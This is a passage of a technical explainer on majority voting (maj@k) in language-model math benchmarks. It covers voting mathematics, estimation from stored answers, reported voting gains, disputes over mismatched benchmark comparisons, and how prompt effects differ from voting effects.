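|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, 30, 20, 10 | 51.2% | 77.0% | 98.0% | nearly 100% |
| 40, 35, 25 | 41.0% | 60.5% | 83.4% | 96.5% |
| 51, 49 | 52.7% | 55.7% | 63.6% | 73.7% |

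Published scores often come from a few dozen votes. If a problem's answers have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%, a 64-sample vote picks the 40% answer only about 74% of the time, by the same normal approximation. A maj@64 score can therefore differ from the share of problems whose modal answer is correct, because the result is partly random on every problem where the top two answers are close. On the log that Bay and Yearick examined, however, the whole-test score levelled off at about 64 votes.

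### Why a test score can rise and then fall

When there are only two possible answers, each problem's voting accuracy moves in one direction: up if the right answer has a probability q above one half, down if q is below it. For an odd number of votes k, the change from adding two more is

C(k, (k+1)/2) × [q(1 − q)]^((k+1)/2) × (2q − 1)

Two more votes can change the outcome only if the answers are one vote apart. Either the right answer is one behind and both new votes go to it, or it is one ahead and both go against it. The factor 2q − 1 sets the direction of the change. The factor q(1 − q) sets how long the changes go on. It is largest when q is near one half, so the vote on a close problem keeps changing over many samples, while the vote on a lopsided problem settles after a few.

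A test mixes problems of both kinds, so its average accuracy can change direction as votes are added. In an example from Liu, a model has a 90% chance of solving each of 70% of the problems and a 40% chance of solving each of the rest, and every problem has only one possible wrong answer.

| Votes | Problems solved 90% of the time | Problems solved 40% of the time | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
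| 1 | 90.0% | 40.0% | 75.0% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 35.2% | 78.6% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 31.7% | 78.9% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 29.0% | 78.5% |
| 11 | 100.0% | 24.7% | 77.4% |
| 51 | 100.0% | 7.4% | 72.2% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 70.0% |

The score peaks at five votes. By then, accuracy on the easy problems can barely rise further, while accuracy on the hard ones is still falling. With unlimited votes, the model scores lower than with one. Bay and Yearick call this limit a "modal ceiling", but in this example every score in the table is above it.

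Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, found this pattern in real data and worked out where the peak should be. If a share α of the problems has solve rate p₁, above one half, and the rest have solve rate p₂, below it, a score that rises and then falls peaks at the odd number closest to

k* = 2 × ln[α(2p₁ − 1) / ((1 − α)(1 − 2p₂))] / ln[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

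For Liu's example this is 4.6, and the peak is indeed at five votes.

Their experiments used GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice tests. One of these, AVeriTeC, has 500 claims that the model must sort into four categories, such as "supported" or "not enough evidence". As the number of votes went from 2 to 1,000, accuracy rose and then fell. It rose steadily on the claims where the right category was the model's most probable answer, and fell steadily on the rest. On one of the claims where voting hurt, the model chose the right category 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56%.

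With four categories, wrong answers often have to coincide. Contest problems allow many more answers, so accuracy on a single problem can rise with the number of votes before it falls. Suppose that the right answer has a probability of 30%, one wrong answer has 34%, and the remaining 36% is spread so thinly that no other answer comes up twice. The right answer wins 30.0% of the time with one vote, 32.8% with three and 40.4% with five. The first few extra votes mainly eliminate the scattered errors, which helps both leading answers. With many more votes, the wrong answer's small lead decides the result, and the right answer's chance of winning falls toward zero. A gain from a few votes therefore doesn't prove that the model's most probable answer is correct.

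A score can also fall before it rises. In another of Liu's examples, 5/24 of the problems have a solve rate of 20%, another 5/24 have a rate of 60%, and the model always solves the rest. The score starts at 75.0%, drops to 73.8% at five votes and eventually rises to 79.2%. An evaluator who stopped at five votes would conclude that voting lowers the score.

A flat curve can be misleading too. With two possible answers, each extra vote raises the score on a problem with a 60% solve rate by exactly as much as it lowers the score on a problem with a 40% solve rate. A test with equal numbers of the two would therefore have the same score at every k, even while the scores on individual problems kept changing. Liu also proved that no finite set of measured scores determines the limit without some further assumption about the problems, because problems with solve rates arbitrarily close to 50% can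 need arbitrarily many votes to approach their limits. For example, problems with solve rates of 51% and 49% score 74% and 26% after 1,001 votes, but their limits are 100% and 0%.

*Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* uses the same mathematics to warn about choosing k by trial on a set of practice problems. If the modal answer is correct on most of the problems, a larger k can look better overall, and this can hide a minority of problems on which the larger k makes a wrong answer more stable.

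### Estimating maj@k from stored answers

An evaluator can store n answers to each problem and reuse them for every value of k up to n. A common procedure is to draw many random subsets of k answers and average the results of the votes. Averaging over all possible subsets is better because it removes the randomness of drawing them. This average is also an unbiased estimate of the accuracy of a vote among k new answers, since any k of the stored answers are as good a sample as k new ones.

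The ten invented answers to the marble problem show how to calculate it without listing the subsets. There were four 7s, three 15s, two 6s and one 10, and 7 is correct. For k = 5 there are 252 subsets, which can be grouped by how many 7s they contain:

- With four 7s, the vote is always right. There are 6 such subsets.
- With three 7s, it is also always right. There are 60.
- With two 7s, the result depends on the other three answers, which can be chosen in 20 ways. In 6 of these they are all different, so 7 wins. In 13 they include one pair, so 7 ties and wins half the time. In the last one they are all 15, and 7 loses. There are 6 ways to choose the two 7s, so this adds 6 × (6 + 13/2) = 75.
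- With one 7 or none, it cannot win or tie, because there are only three different wrong answers to fill the other places.

Maj@5 is therefore (6 + 60 + 75)/252, or 56%, compared with 46% for maj@3 and 40% for a single sample. The estimate of maj@10 is 100%, but it comes from only one majority vote. Estimates are much less reliable when k is close to n, because the subsets overlap almost completely.

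*Which Answers Agree?* (Gui, Chen and Shen, 2026) turns this kind of counting into a general algorithm. For each possible number of correct answers in the subset, the algorithm goes through the wrong answers one at a time. It tracks how many places are filled and how many wrong answers are tied with the right one, and drops every combination in which a wrong answer has more votes than the right one. The amount of computation depends on k and the number of different answers, not on the number of subsets, which is about 1.8 billion billion for 33 votes out of 64 stored answers. In tests on five sets of stored answers at three values of k each, the exact calculation was faster than drawing 2,000 random subsets in 14 of the 15 cases.

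Computing maj@k requires the answers themselves, but many published logs record only whether each answer was right or wrong. Those labels are enough for pass@1, pass@k and G-Pass@k, which depend only on the number of correct samples. Gui and colleagues show how much maj@k can vary when the labels stay the same, using a problem with 20 stored answers, 8 of them correct, and a vote among nine. If the 12 wrong answers all agree, the right answer needs at least five of the nine votes, and it wins 20.5% of the time. If the 12 wrong answers are all different, two votes are enough, and it wins 97.8% of the time.

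The true accuracy always lies between the values for complete agreement and complete disagreement among the errors, because merging two wrong answers into one can never help the right answer. This range is often too wide to be useful. On SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test of graduate-level knowledge, labels alone left nine-vote accuracy uncertain by 16 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model. Adding the number of invalid answers and the number of options per question reduced this to between 8 and 14 points. Limiting the number of options helps little on AIME, where each problem has 999 possible wrong answers.

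Even the narrower ranges could not show whether voting with 17 samples was better than voting with 9. On SuperGPQA, the range from the incomplete logs included both gains and losses for all four models, while the full answer counts showed that the extra votes added 0.2 to 0.6 points.

Some evaluators use the labels to count how often more than half of the votes are correct. This score is stricter than maj@k and can't exceed it when each problem has one correct answer. Across 104 combinations of model and test, Gui and colleagues found that nine-vote accuracy was higher by a median of 5.8 points.

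An exact calculation still depends on how the evaluator's program extracts and compares the answers. Gui and colleagues scored MATH-500 solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model not trained to follow instructions. When the program accepted only boxed answers, 36.5% of the solutions had no usable answer, and nine-vote accuracy was 37.4%. Accuracy rose to 54.9% with a program that could find and compare mathematical expressions elsewhere in the text.

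An evaluator must decide whether to treat invalid answers as abstentions or count them together as one wrong answer, which can then win the vote. This choice changed accuracy by at most 0.3 points on SuperGPQA and GPQA, where invalid answers were rare, but by as much as 49 points on an older collection of reasoning tasks, where 23% of the answers were invalid.

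## How much voting has added on competition mathematics

In published results on competition mathematics, majority voting has added about 3 to 30 percentage points to single-sample accuracy. The table below draws on five sources. Lewkowycz and colleagues tested Minerva in 2022, and Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* covers three models from March 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, which was trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an open model of the same kind, along with R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, and several smaller models that DeepSeek trained on R1's solutions. The newest rows come from *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), for which Hariri, Chen and colleagues sampled 80 answers to every problem and released them as Scorio.

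Each year given is the year the model was released. Results from before 2025 are historical, and the strongest current models are well ahead of every model listed.

| Year | Model | Test | Prompt | k | Single sample | Maj@k | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (history) | Minerva 8B | MATH | 4-shot CoT | 256 | 14.1% | 25.4% | 11.3 |
| 2022 (history) | Minerva 62B | MATH | 4-shot CoT | 256 | 27.6% | 43.4% | 15.8 |
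| 2022 (history) | Minerva 540B | MATH | 4-shot CoT | 64 | 33.6% | 50.3% | 16.7 |
| 2024 (history) | Claude 3 Haiku | MATH | 4-shot CoT | 32 | 40.9% | 50.3% | 9.4 |
| 2024 (history) | Claude 3 Sonnet | MATH | 4-shot CoT | 32 | 40.5% | 55.1% | 14.6 |
| 2024 (history) | Claude 3 Opus | MATH | 4-shot CoT | 32 | 61% | 73.7% | 12.7 |
| 2024 (history) | GPT-4o | AIME 2024 | Not given | 64 | 9.3% | 13.4% | 4.1 |
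| 2024 (history) | o1-preview | AIME 2024 | Not given | 64 | 44.6% | 56.7% | 12.1 |
| 2024 (history) | o1 | AIME 2024 | Not given | 64 | 74.4% | 83.3% | 8.9 |
| 2024 (history) | QwQ-32B-Preview | AIME 2024 | Zero-shot | 64 | 50.0% | 60.0% | 10.0 |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero | AIME 2024 | Zero-shot | 16 | 77.9% | 86.7% | 8.8 |
| 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | AIME 2024 | Zero-shot | Probably 64 | 79.8% | 86.7% | 6.9 |
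| 2025 | R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AIME 2024 | Zero-shot | 64 | 28.9% | 52.7% | 23.8 |
| 2025 | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | AIME 2024 | Zero-shot | 64 | 50.4% | 80.0% | 29.6 |
| 2025 | R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | AIME 2024 | Zero-shot | 64 | 55.5% | 83.3% | 27.8 |
| 2025 | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | AIME 2024 | Zero-shot | 64 | 69.7% | 80.0% | 10.3 |
| 2025 | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | AIME 2024 | Zero-shot | 64 | 70.0% | 86.7% | 16.7 |
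| 2025 | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | Zero-shot | 64 | 72.6% | 83.3% | 10.7 |
| 2025 | Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | Four contests, 2024–25 | Zero-shot CoT | 80 | 75.6% | 78.3% | 2.8 |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-20b, low effort | Five contests, 2025–26 | Zero-shot CoT | 80 | 32.9% | 45.7% | 12.8 |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-20b, medium effort | Five contests, 2025–26 | Zero-shot CoT | 80 | 62.8% | 80.1% | 17.3 |
| 2025 | gpt-oss-20b, high effort | Five contests, 2025–26 | Zero-shot CoT | 80 | 73.0% | 85.5% | 12.5 |
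| 2026 | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Five contests, 2025–26 | Zero-shot CoT | 80 | 83.1% | 89.3% | 6.1 |

Gains are in percentage points, calculated before rounding. The four older contests, with 120 problems in total, are AIME 2024, AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and the Brown University Math Olympiad. The five newer contests, with 186 problems in total, are AIME 2026, HMMT November 2025, HMMT February 2026, and the 2025 Carnegie Mellon and Stanford tournaments.

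### From Minerva to o1

With 256 votes, the 62B Minerva model scored 43.4% on MATH, about ten points more than the 540B model's single greedy answer. Lewkowycz and colleagues gave much the same explanation for the gains from voting as Wang and colleagues had, that correct solutions agree with each other more than wrong ones do. Voting also helped on 272 undergraduate science problems from MIT courses, where 64 votes raised the 540B model's score from 17.6% to 30.8%, a somewhat smaller gain than on MATH. Because the baselines are greedy, these gains also include any difference between greedy decoding and sampling.

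Two years later, Claude 3 Opus scored 61% on MATH with a single answer, more than Minerva 540B had scored with 64 votes. Similarly, o1-preview scored 44.6% on AIME 2024 with a single answer, compared with 13.4% for GPT-4o with 64 votes. Training also raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024 much more than voting did. Its single-sample accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning, and voting then added 8.8 points.

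*DeepSeek-R1* explains GPT-4o's small gain this way: the samples in a vote are independent, so none can build on another, and a model that rarely backtracks or corrects itself tends to repeat the same kinds of failure. A model that reasons at length can revise its work within a single attempt. The paper still describes voting as a complement to R1's long reasoning, which can get stuck on a wrong path.

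### How solid the AIME 2024 gains are

Most of the voted AIME scores in the table correspond to a whole number of questions out of 30, as one vote per question would produce. R1 and R1-Zero both got 26 right. The 7B distilled model got 25 and the 14B model got 24, so the smaller model's apparent lead after voting is one question.

The choice of baseline can matter even more. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports 64 separate runs of the 14B distilled model on AIME 2024. They averaged 69.2%, close to DeepSeek's own 69.7%, but individual runs ranged from 56.7% to 80.0%. With the lowest or highest run as the baseline, DeepSeek's voted score of 80.0% would show a gain of 23 points or zero, respectively. DeepSeek's figure of 10.3 points is more believable because the average of many runs supports its baseline.

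R1-Zero's gain from voting also fell from 15.7 points to 8.8 between versions of DeepSeek's paper. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025) quotes the earlier figures, 71.0% for a single sample and 86.7% with voting. The later version keeps the voted score but raises the single-sample score to 77.9%. The *Brief analysis* also mistakenly attributes the 86.7% to a tweak in the reinforcement learning, but that score comes from voting, which doesn't change the model.

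### The Scorio answer banks

The gains that Hariri and colleagues measured are the most useful for judging current models. Both scores come from the same 80 answers, so neither luck in a single run nor a change of decoding method can inflate the difference. The contests are recent, and 186 problems give a finer measurement than 30. The single-sample averages also changed little when repeated. Three more sets of 80 answers from gpt-oss-20b at medium effort averaged between 63.1% and 63.5%, compared with 62.8% for the set in the table.

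gpt-oss-20b is an open model from OpenAI with a setting for how much it reasons. At low effort its responses averaged about 1,800 tokens, at medium 12,300 and at high 37,300. The voting gain was largest at medium effort. Even with 80 votes, the low-effort setting scored 17 points less than a single medium-effort response.

Part of the gain at high effort may come from responses that never finished. Hariri and colleagues capped responses at 81,920 tokens, and 16% of the high-effort responses reached the cap. A response that stops before giving an answer counts as wrong in the single-sample score but is left out of the vote. Suppose that 30 of the 80 responses to a question reach the cap without giving an answer and the other 50 are all correct. Voting raises the score on that question from 62.5% to 100%, even though all the answers agree. If none of the capped responses earned credit, about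 87% of the finished responses were correct, slightly more than the voted score of 85.5%. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because finished responses come disproportionately from easier questions.

Unfinished responses can't explain the medium-effort gain of 17.3 points. Only 32 of those 14,880 responses reached the cap.

The voted scores are probably a little low because the voting program compared answers as literal strings, while the grading program accepted mathematically equivalent forms.

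Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking had the smallest gain in the table and the highest single-sample score of the 20 model configurations that Hariri and colleagues ran on the older contests. Voting raised its score from 75.6% to 77.7% with eight votes and 78.3% with 80. On 52 of the 120 questions, all 80 answers were correct, so voting could not improve its score on those.

### Why the gain shrinks near the top

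With unlimited votes, a model solves exactly the problems whose modal answer is correct. If qᵢ is the single-sample solve rate on problem i, and N is the number of problems, then

long-run voting gain = (1/N) × [Σ (1 − qᵢ) over problems where the right answer leads − Σ qᵢ over the rest]

A problem with a 60% solve rate adds 0.4 to the bracket if the right answer is the most common one, while a problem with a 30% solve rate subtracts 0.3 if a wrong answer is more common. Problems that the model always or never solves contribute nothing.

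Voting can never add more than the gap between the single-sample score and 100%. A model with a very low score usually has few problems on which the right answer is the most common one. Large gains tend to come from models with middling scores, which solve many problems some of the time. gpt-oss-20b fits this pattern. Voting added 12.8, 17.3 and 12.5 points when its single-sample accuracy was 33%, 63% and 73%, respectively.

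Voting fixed errors about as effectively at high effort as at medium effort, even though its gain fell from 17.3 points to 12.5. At medium effort, the single-sample score was 37.2 points below 100%, and voting recovered 47% of that gap. At high effort, it recovered 46% of a 27.0-point gap. For Qwen3.6, which started at 83%, voting recovered 36% of a 16.9-point gap, and for o1 on AIME 2024 it recovered 35%.

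These proportions suggest that voting can add little for the best models. At a single-sample accuracy of 97%, recovering a third to a half of the shortfall would add 1 to 1.5 points, or less than half of one AIME question. The gain could also be zero, since a model that always solves 29 of the 30 questions and never solves the last one scores 96.7% with any number of votes.

### Similar scores, different gains

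Single-sample accuracy limits how much voting can add but is a poor predictor of how much it does add. Claude 3 Haiku scored 40.9% on MATH with one answer per problem and Claude 3 Sonnet scored 40.5%, but with a majority vote over 32 answers, Sonnet led by 4.8 points. If Anthropic used all 5,000 test problems, that lead is far too large to be due to chance.

Two models in DeepSeek's tests show a sharper contrast. With one attempt per question, QwQ-32B-Preview solved 50.0% of AIME 2024 and R1-Distill-Llama-8B solved 50.4%. With 64 votes, QwQ solved 60% (18 of 30 questions) and the distilled model solved 80% (24 of 30). Probably either the distilled model's errors were more scattered or its successes were spread over more questions, but the published scores don't show which.

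The gain from voting also depends on the type of question. OpenAI ran o1 on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice, graduate-level science questions. Its single-sample accuracy was 77.3%, close to its 74.4% on AIME, but voting over 64 samples raised it only to 78.0%. On the biology questions, the score fell slightly with voting, from 69.2% to 68.4%. Wrong answers coincide more often when there are only a few options, but this can't fully explain the small gain, because voting added 5 points to o1-preview's GPQA score.

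Other ways of choosing among samples sometimes beat majority voting and sometimes do worse. For o1, OpenAI used a learned scoring function to choose from 1,000 samples per problem and scored 93% on AIME, compared with 83% for a 64-sample vote. Hariri and colleagues had Qwen3.6 grade each response without seeing the official answer, then chose the highest-graded one. This beat the vote for gpt-oss-20b at low effort, by 58.1% to 45.7%, but scored 3 to 4 points below it at the other two effort settings and for Qwen3.6 itself. *The Majority is not always right* (2025) weighted eight votes by scores from a separate 7B grading model. In all eight comparisons on sets of 30 contest problems, the weighted vote scored 4 to 20 points lower than the plain vote.

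Researchers who work with open models now often use plain majority voting as the baseline. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026), for example, starts with a 16-sample vote on each of 150 recent contest problems and tests when further evidence should overturn the result.

### Where the contests stand

The best models have little room left to improve on the main short-answer contests. In mid-2025, Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, which xAI commissioned, combined 105 problems from AIME 2025, HMMT 2025 and a set of mock AIME problems. Grok 4 averaged 88%, against 85% for the previous best models, and only 4 problems remained unsolved by any model. A year earlier, according to Epoch AI, language models could solve only the easiest of these problems. By May 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 97% on AIME 2026 and HMMT, according to MathArena.

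Majority voting can't be applied directly to the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which asks for proofs. Two correct proofs of the same theorem may have almost no sentences in common, so a program can't count matching answers. When MathArena tested models on the 2025 IMO, it sampled 32 proofs per problem from each model and ran a knockout tournament in which the same model chose the better proof in each pair. Human graders then scored the winning proof. In MathArena's earlier work, this method had almost doubled the models' performance on proofs.

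Grok 4 scored 12% under that procedure and 21% with a different prompt. Google and OpenAI announced scores equivalent to 83% from unreleased experimental systems. Epoch AI pointed out that, by human experts' ratings, the first five of the six problems were unusually easy for an IMO.

### Gemini Ultra and GPT-4

A voting gain of a few points can reverse the ranking of two models, so it matters whether both were given the same number of attempts. Google's launch of Gemini in December 2023 led to a well-known dispute about this, though it concerned MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, rather than competition mathematics. Google announced a score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra and compared it with GPT-4's 86.4%.

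Gemini's score came from 32 chains of thought per question. The system submitted the majority answer if enough of them agreed, and the greedy answer otherwise. GPT-4's score came from a single answer per question, with five solved examples in the prompt, so both the prompt and the number of samples differed. Critics objected that the headline comparison showed this difference only in small labels. When both models used the five-example prompt, GPT-4 scored 86.4% and Gemini 83.7%. Anthropic later used these figures in its own comparison table.

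In Google's defence, its technical report included the five-example scores and a 32-sample score of 87.3% for GPT-4. Gemini led by 2.7 points when both models used the 32-sample method, and GPT-4 led by 2.7 points when both used five examples. The announcement compared scores from different methods, which gave Gemini a lead of 3.6 points.

In the same report, an ordinary vote among 32 samples raised Gemini Ultra's score only from 84.0%, with one greedy chain of thought, to 85.0%. Most of the rise to 90.0% came only when Google added the rule for falling back on the greedy answer. The claim that Gemini was better than GPT-4 at MMLU therefore depended on this way of combining samples, which helped Gemini more than it helped GPT-4.

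### Grok 3 and o3-mini-high

The second dispute was about contest mathematics. In February 2025, xAI announced Grok 3 with a chart of AIME 2025 scores that placed two Grok 3 reasoning models above OpenAI's o3-mini-high. The full height of the Grok bars showed cons@64, the score from a 64-sample vote, which was 93.3% for Grok 3. For o3-mini-high, the chart gave only a single-sample score.

OpenAI employees called the chart misleading. TechCrunch reported that with one attempt per problem, both Grok models scored below o3-mini-high. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts in the past.

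This reply has some merit. OpenAI's launch chart for o1 used solid bars for single-sample accuracy and a shaded extension for the 64-sample vote, and xAI's chart followed the same convention. But OpenAI was comparing its own models, and its appendix listed both scores for GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1, so readers could compare the models on either measure. On xAI's chart, readers could compare single-sample scores by ignoring the extensions, but there was no 64-vote score for o3-mini-high.

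Among models in the table with single-sample scores between 70% and 85%, voting added 3 to 17 points. If two models were equally good, we would therefore expect one model's voted score to be several points higher than the other's single-sample score.

### What a fair comparison holds fixed

A fair comparison of two models uses the same questions and the same score, either single-sample accuracy for both or maj@k with the same k for both. A chart can show both scores if it does so for every model. Labelling a mismatch helps, but the comparison is still unfair. Anthropic's table puts Claude 3 Opus's 95.0% on GSM8K, from a single zero-shot answer, next to Gemini Ultra's 94.4%, from a 32-sample vote. Readers can tell from the labels that Opus had the harder task, but not what either model would have scored under the other's conditions.

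Coverage scores should be compared with the same care. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) reports 96.7% pass@32 on AIME 2026 for a base model, which has not yet been trained into an assistant. Pass@32 counts a problem as solved if any of 32 samples is correct, so this score doesn't show that the model matches GPT-5.5, which scored 97%.

Models being compared also need the same tools. Epoch AI criticised xAI for reporting AIME and HMMT scores obtained with access to Python, since the contest problems are meant to be solved by hand. One AIME 2025 problem asks for the number of ordered triples of positive integers up to 3⁶ whose cubes sum to a multiple of 3⁷. No model had solved it without code at the time, but a short program can solve it easily.

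Token limits and prompts should match too, unless the purpose is to compare each model at its best settings. In that case the evaluator has to put similar effort into finding good settings for each. For example, DeepSeek found that few-shot prompts consistently lowered R1's performance, so giving every model Minerva's four solved problems would put R1 at a disadvantage.

The program that reads the answers can by itself change the result of a comparison. In the MATH-500 test by Gui and colleagues, accepting only boxed answers lowered the score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by more than 17 points. Oat-Zero, a version of that model with further reinforcement learning, almost always boxed its answers, so its score fell only from 78.5% to 78.4%. The rule therefore widened the gap between the two models from 24 points to 41.

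What counts as a single attempt is also becoming less obvious. xAI describes Grok 4 Heavy as several agents that work on a task in parallel and then cross-evaluate their outputs. An evaluator could record the system's one final answer as pass@1, although the system has already sampled and compared several solutions. Comparing that score with an ordinary model's single-sample score would repeat the mismatch in the Grok 3 chart, but without a cons@64 label to identify it.

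## Separating the effect of the prompt from the effect of the vote

Published scores often differ in both the prompt and the number of samples. On GPQA Diamond, Anthropic's results table for Claude 3 Opus gives 50.4% for a single answer with a zero-shot prompt and 59.5% for a 32-sample vote with five solved examples in the prompt. The accompanying text gives 53.3% for a single answer with the five examples. The examples therefore account for 2.9 of the 9.1 points, and the vote for the other 6.2.

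### The two-by-two design

An evaluator can separate the two effects by testing both prompts with both numbers of samples, on the same problems. The scores in this example are invented:

| Prompt | One sample | Vote among k samples |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 20% | 24% |
| Chain of thought | 50% | 65% |

Using a chain of thought adds 30 points to a single answer and 41 points to a majority-vote answer. Voting adds 4 points to direct answers and 15 points to answers with a chain of thought.

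The lowest and highest scores differ by 45 points. Adding reasoning first raises the score by 30 points, and the vote then adds 15. Adding the vote first raises it by only 4, and reasoning then adds 41. The 11-point discrepancy arises because voting helps more when the model reasons, which statisticians call an interaction. Since those 11 points come from using reasoning and voting together, the clearest report gives all four scores.

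Mathematically, voting should do little to improve direct answers. If the whole answer is a single token, greedy decoding returns the most likely answer, and a vote converges to the same answer as the number of samples grows. Voting over many samples can then beat an average random sample, but not a single greedy answer. With a CoT, voting can also beat greedy decoding, because the greedy chain may not end at the most likely answer.

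Anthropic's MATH scores fill three of the four cells in a similar design, which compares zero-shot and four-shot CoT prompts:

| Model | Zero-shot, one sample | Four-shot, one sample | Four-shot, 32 votes | Effect of examples | Voting gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.1% | 61% | 73.7% | +0.9 | +12.7 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 43.1% | 40.5% | 55.1% | −2.6 | +14.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 38.9% | 40.9% | 50.3% | +2.0 | +9.4 |

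Voting added 5 points more for Sonnet than for Haiku, but the examples in the prompt hurt Sonnet and helped Haiku. As a result, the combined gains from the zero-shot answers to the votes were similar, at 12.0 points for Sonnet and 11.4 for Haiku. The scores don't include a zero-shot vote, so they can't show whether Sonnet would have done even better by voting with the zero-shot prompt.

*Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) comes closer to the full design. It tests reasoning models with and without their long thinking stage, using one sample or many. Skipping the thinking stage became more competitive on pass@k as k grew. Choosing among several attempts without thinking beat a single attempt with full thinking and took less time. Extra samples can therefore make up for some of the missing reasoning, which is the opposite of the interaction in the invented example.

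### What a request to reason adds

In 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues introduced chain-of-thought (CoT) prompting in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. They put worked solutions into few-shot prompts, which had previously shown only questions and answers. This required new examples for each kind of task, a requirement Kojima and colleagues removed by using the phrase "Let's think step by step". According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook account, the general phrase often helped less than examples written for the task, and both methods worked only in sufficiently large models. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a later analysis of 20 benchmarks by Sprague and colleagues, in which CoT prompting produced large gains mainly on tasks with several reasoning steps and often almost no gain on tests of knowledge.

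Models in 2022 tended to answer immediately unless the prompt led them to reason. Most recent models reason without being told to, so a test "without CoT" can now mean either that the evaluator prevented the model from reasoning or that the evaluator didn't ask it to.

Preventing a model from reasoning before it answers still greatly lowers its accuracy. Greenblatt (2025), in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, gave Claude Opus 4.5 a set of 907 mostly easy competition problems. The prompt told the model to answer immediately, and the evaluation software started the model's reply with "Answer:". Opus 4.5 scored 45.2% this way and 90.6% when it could use up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning. Reasoning added 45.4 points, and a majority vote could add at most another 9.4.

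The prompt matters even when the model answers immediately. Stating the problem five times instead of once raised the score to 51.2%, perhaps because the repeated text lets the model do more computation before it answers.

Greenblatt assembled a new set of problems because Opus 4.5 got 80% to 90% on MATH and on old AIME and AMC contests without any reasoning. (The AMC is the qualifying contest for AIME.) Its success did not appear to depend on how hard the problems were, which is strong evidence that it had memorised many of the answers. On such tests, subtracting the direct score from the CoT score understates how much reasoning helps with unfamiliar problems.

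Redwood Research's *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* attributes most of the capability gains in models since GPT-4 to written-out reasoning. Their ability to answer immediately has also improved, but more slowly.

Asking a model to reason adds much less if it would have reasoned anyway. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared prompts on GSM8K using greedy decoding and three small models from 2024. Mathstral is specialised for mathematics, Qwen2.5 is a general model with strong reasoning scores, and Llama 3.1 is a general model without an emphasis on reasoning.

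| Model | Problem only | With "Let's think step by step" | Best few-shot CoT score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathstral-7B | 83.8% | 86.1% | 74.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 88.6% | 90.9% | 87.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |

The few-shot scores are each model's best with examples from the GSM8K training set. The phrase added 2.3 points for Mathstral and for Qwen, or about 30 of the roughly 1,300 questions. It added 14.1 points for Llama, which sometimes answered before reasoning. On a problem about mixing fruit drinks, for example, Llama first gave a wrong answer of 16 litres, then worked out the correct total of 15, but continued and abandoned that answer. Mathstral, also given only the problem, worked through the steps in order and got 15.

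These are grade-school problems, so the sizes of the effects may not be the same on contest problems. But the pattern fits MathArena's finding that Gemini 3 Flash did better when the prompt didn't ask it to think step by step.

Prompt labels can hide this change. *STEM* (2025) reports that zero-shot prompting "without CoT" beat few-shot CoT on both GSM8K and MATH for models of several sizes. The paper suggests a model may carry out the steps internally. A simpler possibility is that the models wrote out their reasoning without being asked to, as Mathstral did.

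### Solved examples and answer formats

Few-shot examples once showed models how to reason, but for stronger models their main effect may now be to show where to put the answer.

In Pushkin and colleagues' tests, Mathstral scored almost 10 points less with solved examples than with the problem alone. They attribute this to the model having to imitate an unfamiliar style, which distracts it from the mathematics. Mathstral scored up to 85.5% when the examples were its own correct solutions. For Qwen, the paper's text reports a drop of about five points, but the results table includes a few-shot score of 87.6%, only one point below the score for the problem alone.

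The method of extracting answers made a much larger difference. Pushkin and colleagues' simplest program looked for a number after four hash signs, the format in the GSM8K examples. With one example in the prompt, Qwen scored 3.0% by that rule, but 86.9% when they prompted it to restate its final answer. With 16 examples, the rule-based score rose to 81.1%, while the score from restated answers fell slightly to 84.5%. An evaluator who relied on the rule would have concluded that the extra examples greatly improved Qwen's reasoning.

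In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) found the same problem in widely used evaluation software. For GSM8K, the software took the last number in a response as the answer, but zero-shot responses often put the answer in a box and then continued. After they corrected this, zero-shot CoT matched or beat prompts with eight solved examples in most of their tests of recent models on GSM8K and MATH. Examples written by DeepSeek-R1 or another stronger model usually failed to beat zero-shot CoT too. The content of the examples had little effect on the stronger models tested, and replacing half of the examples' words with "XXX" usually made little difference.

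Older and weaker models, such as LLaMA2-7B and the 1B version of LLaMA3.2, still gained substantially from examples after the correction. The early findings about few-shot CoT may therefore be right about the models of the time but unreliable for current ones.

Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion for reasoning models in *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, where CoT prompts improved accuracy in 72% of their comparisons. The 32B model distilled from R1 scored 10.0% on AIME 2024 with the problem alone, 13.3% with "Let's think step by step", 56.7% with one solved example and 43.3% with five.

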